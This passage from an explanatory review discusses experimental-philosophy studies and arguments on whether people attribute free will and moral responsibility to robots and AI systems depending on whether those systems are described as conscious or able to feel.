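Students rated the conscious robots as having slightly more free will, a borderline significant difference (F(1, 274) = 3.89, p = .05). The difference was 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.6. It accounts for roughly 1.4% of the variation in free will ratings, compared with 34% in Shepherd's experiment.

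This gap has at least two possible explanations. Some of Shepherd's effect may have come from what he told people about deliberation, in which case his figures overstate the importance of feeling. The Georgia State students may also not have fully believed what they read. One group read that the robots really feel and see and the other that they only appear to, yet the groups' ratings of conscious sensations differed by just 0.91 of a point. If many students ignored the description, the second study understates the importance of feeling. The figures are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

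### Which feelings carry the effect

Nahmias and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate which kinds of feeling accounted for the difference in free will ratings. For each kind, they calculated how much the conscious description raised its ratings (*a*) and how strongly those ratings predicted free will ratings, holding the description and the other kinds of feeling constant (*b*). Multiplying *a* by *b* gives the part of the description's effect on free will ratings that is explained by that kind of feeling.

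| Route to free will | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strawsonian emotions | .40 | .37 | .148 |
| Basic emotions | .59 | .19 | .112 |
| Conscious sensations | .91 | .04 | .036 |
| Sum | | | .296 |

The remaining direct effect is only .0034, so the parts add up to about .30, which matches the total of .31 apart from rounding. About half of the effect runs through Strawsonian emotions, even though the description changed ratings of these the least. It changed ratings of sensations the most, but these hardly predicted ratings of free will. People seem to attribute more free will to a robot for being able to feel guilt than for being able to smell food, as the caring proposal predicts.

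However, this analysis, like the mediation analysis of bypassing, assumes a causal direction. Each student read a randomly assigned description, but the belief that robots feel guilt was not randomly assigned, and some students may have concluded that the robots feel guilt because they already thought the robots were free. *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, a methodological paper on such analyses, explains why neither reversing the arrows nor comparing model fit can show which model is right.

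There is some evidence that judgments about agency, possibly including free will, can also affect judgments about consciousness. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) told some people that a humanoid machine's inner workings are deterministic and others that they are indeterministic. Average agreement that the machine has a conscious mental life was 2.54 out of 7 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. The difference persisted in a second experiment, at 2.71 against 3.98, after they removed a reference to conscious decisions from the question. In a third experiment, where consciousness ratings differed less, they found evidence that judgments about agency explained at least some of the effect. These could have been judgments about free will, deliberate choice or moral knowledge, and the data could not single out free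 will. Consciousness and free will may therefore each make people more willing to attribute the other.

The wording of the scales is a further difficulty. The Strawsonian scale contains statements about guilt and regret as well as two about caring what happens to oneself and to others, so its result cannot separate the effect of caring from that of guilt. It also mentions feeling guilty after doing wrong, and the free will scale mentions acting freely when behaving morally or immorally, so part of the connection between the scales may come from this shared moral content. The students all attended one university, and they were about 20 years old on average and roughly 70% women.

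### Emotion, intelligence and character

Nahmias and colleagues suggest that, if later research supports their findings, people care more about whether an agent has emotions than about whether it can deliberate or reason. Their second study cannot support this comparison, because the analysis included only the scales that the description had affected, and reasoning was not one of them. This is to be expected, since both kinds of robot behave equally intelligently. To learn how much reasoning matters, they would have had to describe some robots as reasoning badly. They do expect that people would attribute less free will to a human with severely impaired reasoning.

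Nahmias (2019), in *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?*, reports studies of imagined robots and aliens described as having or lacking conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence. Judgments about free will generally followed judgments about conscious emotions more closely than judgments about the other capacities. People were also more willing to attribute free will to aliens than to robots, and they rated dogs and dolphins nearly as high as human adults. The animal ratings are useful evidence because dogs have obvious emotions but reason much less well than adult humans. But dogs also have biological bodies like ours, and Nahmias acknowledges that many people seem to think a biological body is important for free will.

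Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), a blog response to the essay, suggests another reason emotion might matter. People may see a decision as freer when no calculation could settle it, which would make choosing a lover a clearer case of free will than choosing an insurance policy. If so, an unfeeling robot seems unfree because its choices look like calculations, not because nothing matters to it. An experiment could test this by giving an unfeeling robot a choice with no correct answer, but neither of the chapter's studies varied the kind of choice.

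People might think free will requires the capacity to care without thinking that an act is free only when it expresses what the agent cares about. Nahmias and colleagues say that their findings, if they hold up, support theories that tie free action to this kind of self-expression. Shepherd had evidence against those theories. In his first experiment, Jim punched someone and was described either as a violent man with "KILL" tattooed on his fist or as a pacifist who taught conflict resolution. Whether the punch fitted his values made no significant difference to free will ratings. In a second experiment, where Jim sometimes punched with a hand he could not consciously control, his character did matter, but far less than conscious control. These results are compatible with the caring proposal, because both versions of Jim can plainly care about things, but they give little support to the self-expression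 theories.

### Responsible but not free

The conscious robots in the second study did not receive significantly higher ratings for moral responsibility. Nahmias suggests, based on this and his later studies, that ordinary people, unlike many philosophers, separate free will from the control that responsibility requires. He thinks they may hold an intelligent robot responsible even when they are less willing to call it free. His essay, published on 1 April, introduced the subject with an invented case of a Japanese care robot held responsible for agreeing to a patient's request for a lethal dose of drugs.

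Conscious Entities suggests that people may be confusing causal responsibility, which even a faulty brake can have, with moral responsibility. This is less plausible for the second study, where participants rated whether robots deserve blame, punishment and reward. The effect on free will barely reached significance and the effect on responsibility did not, but this does not show that the two effects differ. Shepherd found that ratings of responsibility closely followed ratings of free will, and Nahmias and colleagues describe their responsibility results as inconsistent.

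### Feelings that do nothing

The third description, which Nahmias and colleagues left out of their main analysis, concerned robots whose consciousness is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on what they do. Such a robot might feel regret but would behave the same way without it. Comparing it with an ordinary conscious robot could show whether people think a free agent only needs to have feelings or also needs those feelings to influence its actions. This question connects the robot studies to the bypassing account. If people think that free agents must both care about things and act on what they care about, they should rate the epiphenomenal robot as less free.

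The students' answers about the two kinds of robot did not differ significantly. Nahmias and colleagues think this is probably because epiphenomenal consciousness is hard to explain. If the students did understand it, the result would be awkward for the researchers, since it would suggest that feelings with no effects can still make an agent seem free. But the study only just detected a difference in free will ratings even between robots with feelings and robots with none, so it could easily have missed a smaller drop for robots whose feelings had no effects.

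## Whether people mean felt experience, and how they see real AI systems (2020–2026)

The robot studies rely on readers taking "conscious" to mean that a robot feels something. Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater doubt that they do in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* (2021). They suggest that in everyday speech people mostly call someone conscious when she is awake, aware of things or in control of what she is doing. For example, a patient regains consciousness after an operation, and a shopper makes a conscious decision to spend less. Consciousness in these senses is obviously connected to free will, since nobody chooses anything under anaesthetic. They also cite research suggesting that non-philosophers mostly do not use the concept of phenomenal consciousness. If Sytsma and Snater are right, people who deny free will to a nonconscious robot may only mean that it is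 not aware of what it is doing.

Dictionaries partly support them. *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* quotes the entries for "conscious" from two online dictionaries. Most of the definitions concern wakefulness, awareness and deliberate action, but both dictionaries also give a sense closer to the philosophers' one, "known to oneself; felt" in one and "personally felt" in the other.

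### A copy of yourself

To find out which judgments go together, Sytsma and Snater recruited 886 people through Google advertisements for a free personality test. They came from over 100 countries and were 25 on average. One group of 482 imagined that scientists scanned them and built an android that looked exactly like them and ran a perfect computer simulation of their brain. The other 404 imagined a physical copy of themselves, built molecule by molecule, and read that the scientists could not copy a non-physical soul, if there was one. Everyone rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

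| The duplicate would | Android | Physical copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| have free will | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| be aware of itself | 4.76 | 4.83 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 |
| be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 |

People leaned slightly towards granting free will to both duplicates, and their ratings for the two did not differ significantly. After Sytsma and Snater corrected for the number of comparisons, only the ratings for feeling pain, being alive and deserving human rights differed significantly.

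They then ran four versions of a cluster analysis, which groups statements that people rated similarly. In all four, free will was grouped with being conscious, being self-conscious and being aware of oneself. Having emotions was usually further away, next to having moods, but in one analysis the free will group was closest to a group containing emotions, moods and being alive. Feeling pain and seeing colours were always far apart, which is surprising if people have a single concept that covers everything felt.

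Sytsma and Snater used a difficult attention check, and only 41% of those who reached it passed. When they analysed only the people who had passed, free will and emotions still fell into separate groups. The two also stayed separate among 102 native English speakers from North America with little or no training in philosophy, the participants most like Nahmias's students. In that smaller sample, free will also grouped with being capable of morality and having goals and ambitions, which is closer to Nahmias's idea of caring.

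A cluster analysis cannot show what people think free will requires, though. Driving requires eyesight, but ratings of who can see and who can drive would not be very similar, because many people with good eyesight have never learned to drive. To test whether a feature is required, researchers have to remove it and see whether people's judgments change. Sytsma and Snater did not test feeling this way, because they did not tell any participants that the duplicate felt nothing.

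In the robot studies, Nahmias and colleagues described one kind of robot as lacking feeling, and they did not rely on the word "conscious" alone. Their stories also named pain, colours and emotions, and the conscious and nonconscious robots both behaved just like humans, so neither seemed asleep or unaware of its surroundings. Some students might still have taken "do not have conscious experiences" to mean that the robots were not aware of what they were doing, but they should then also have rated these robots lower on reasoning and on understanding minds, a scale that includes being aware of one's own thoughts. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups. Sytsma and Snater's objection works better against Shepherd's experiment, where the nonconscious machine also did not "consciously deliberate".

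Sytsma and Snater could still say that people think of an emotion as an inner state that directs attention and behaviour, and give little thought to how it feels, since the stories do not rule this out. Nahmias does not appear to have replied to them in print, although he and his co-authors had already acknowledged that it is controversial whether ordinary people distinguish phenomenal from access consciousness.

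### Determinism and the consciousness of machines

If "conscious" partly means "in control", information about an agent's control should affect how conscious people think it is. Björnsson and Shepherd found such an effect, with people judging their deterministic machine to be less conscious. This meaning of "conscious" probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because it persisted when they asked only about consciously seeing colours and experiencing emotions.

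Their third experiment, with 300 people, also included machines whose makers either could or could not predict and steer their behaviour.

| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| Free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| Deliberates and chooses | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
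| Knows right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.62 |

These results complicate the caring proposal's assumption that people first decide whether a robot has feelings and then judge its freedom. Björnsson and Shepherd's descriptions did not mention feelings, yet determinism lowered ratings of consciousness. Some of the correlation between consciousness and free will in the robot studies could therefore arise because judgments about free will affect judgments about consciousness. This cannot explain the whole correlation, because Shepherd and Nahmias both assigned descriptions of feeling at random and found that free will ratings changed.

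The two right-hand columns suggest that free will is not the whole explanation either. People gave the uncontrollable machine almost a point more free will than the controllable one, but did not think it any more conscious. If judgments about free will drove judgments about consciousness, both should have risen, although with 70 to 78 people in each group the study could have missed a small rise. Judgments about whether the machine knows right from wrong fit the pattern better, since determinism lowered them and controllability made little difference. But Björnsson and Shepherd could not tell whether people call a machine conscious because they think it has moral knowledge or the reverse.

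### Acting and feeling

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner offer a different account of how people connect minds with morality. In a survey with Heather Gray, they found that people judge a mind partly by how well it can plan and act (agency) and partly by how much it can feel (experience). Gray and Wegner argued that perceived agency mainly determines whether people hold something responsible, while perceived experience mainly determines whether they think it deserves protection from harm. For example, people blame corporations that they don't think can suffer, and they protect babies without thinking that babies can plan. On this account, adding feelings to a robot should make people more reluctant to hurt it but do little to make them blame it. That fits Nahmias's second robot study, where the robots with feelings did not get significantly higher ratings for moral responsibility.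 It fits Shepherd's experiment badly, because the conscious machine there did get significantly higher responsibility ratings.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested this account on real systems. They showed 975 US adults short descriptions and pictures of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and an adult human. Each person rated 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100. "Moral agency" in the table combines ratings of how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it deserves to be held responsible for a bad outcome. "Moral patiency" combines ratings of how wrong it would be to harm the thing and how much it deserves moral concern.

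| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (22) | Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy (39) | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23) | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car (55) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) | 95 |

People rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about as low as a rock's. They held the Tesla car about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee, although its experience rating did not differ significantly from the Roomba's. The car's responsibility rating could be partly due to the question about harming a person, since a car, unlike a chess program, can kill someone. Even so, people evidently can assign a machine some responsibility without thinking that it feels much.

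Across the 14 systems, however, perceived experience predicted moral agency about as strongly as perceived agency did. Ladak and colleagues also found that this link between experience and moral agency was stronger for AI systems than for the other things on the list. This would be expected on Nahmias's account but not on Gray and Wegner's. But the researchers did not vary how much feeling the systems seemed to have, so people who see machines as humanlike in general may have given higher ratings on everything. The survey also had no questions about free will, which Nahmias thinks people treat differently from responsibility.

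### What people expect of AI

Ladak and colleagues also cite an earlier US survey in which 10% of people said that ChatGPT was sentient and 20% said that at least some existing AI system was. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) instead asked people how likely they thought it was that AI systems had subjective experience. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave all respondents the same definition of subjective experience, which was experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling, so their results depend less on what people ordinarily mean by "conscious".

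| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | US public | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

A strong majority in both groups agreed that an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. Dreksler and colleagues did not report answers to the same question about a system without it, so it is unclear whether experience made the difference. Most of the public, but not most researchers, thought that an AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Readers of the robot stories who agree with the public may not believe that a robot could feel nothing and still behave exactly like a human. They may picture a less capable machine, and deny it free will for that reason.

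Nahmias also co-authored *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), a study of how people respond to a real AI system's moral judgments. A representative sample of 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing that some came from people and others from GPT-4, then a leading language model. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the source seemed. When the researchers then asked which evaluations came from a computer, participants guessed correctly more often than chance. The researchers did not test whether participants thought GPT-4 was free or could feel anything.

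### Does free will really require feeling?

People could be wrong about this, whatever they believe. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2014 that moral responsibility requires access consciousness but not felt experience. His argument uses zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly like humans but feel nothing. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets it out in steps:

1. Zombies have no felt experience.
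2. Zombies can do everything that humans can do.
3. Humans can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, such as weighing reasons and controlling themselves.
4. Therefore, zombies can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility.
5. Therefore, moral responsibility does not require felt experience.

Madva objects that the second step assumes what Levy needs to prove. On a view like P. F. Strawson's, being responsible involves being able to feel resentment, gratitude and guilt. A zombie can shout that it will never forgive someone, but it cannot feel anger, so it lacks an ability that humans have. Madva also finds it hard to see how anyone could deserve praise without being able to feel what it is like to receive it. Levy could answer that a zombie would still understand the praise and act on it. Madva concedes that the Strawsonian side also relies on intuitions, and doubts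 that either side can find a starting point the other would accept.

According to Nahmias and colleagues, Levy and Shepherd later suggested that a responsible agent needs moral knowledge, and that this knowledge requires felt experience because the agent must understand why pleasure and pain matter.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being that feels nothing could have all the main capacities a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Intentional action, for example, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. But believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. The same may be true of her desire to share what she knows.

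One difficulty is that the teacher in Semler's example can feel. Some of the teacher's desires have no feeling attached, but this does not show that a being with no feelings at all could have desires. Semler has some independent support, because the leading theories define belief by what it represents or by its role in thought and behaviour, and a popular theory of desire does the same. Her case is weakest when it reaches the teacher's ultimate goal. Semler allows that a feeling of fulfilment might accompany that goal, but doubts that the feeling is part of what it means to want a marker.

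Other philosophers argue similarly about free will itself. Christian List argued in 2025 that an AI system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with intentions, a choice between alternatives and control over what it does. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, uses very similar conditions and thinks some systems already meet them. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he recalls realising that large language models "actually fulfill the three conditions for free will". His examples include Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to set itself goals in the video game Minecraft.

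Nahmias does not appear to have answered Semler, List or Martela, but the caring proposal implies a reply. He could grant that Voyager has goals, chooses between options and controls its actions, and still deny that it has free will because it does not care how things turn out. He could also accept Semler's account of the marker but ask why sharing knowledge matters to the teacher. If the answer has to mention satisfaction or disappointment, her desire depends on feeling after all. Semler could respond that something matters to an agent when the agent organises its other plans around it, whether or not the agent feels anything. They would then disagree about whether caring is a feeling or a way of being motivated.

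List could also use Nahmias's own 2006 argument against him. Nahmias argued that anyone who adds a requirement to free will must justify it, and felt emotion is an added requirement. The intuition among ordinary people that might justify it was strong in Shepherd's experiment but weak in Nahmias's own.
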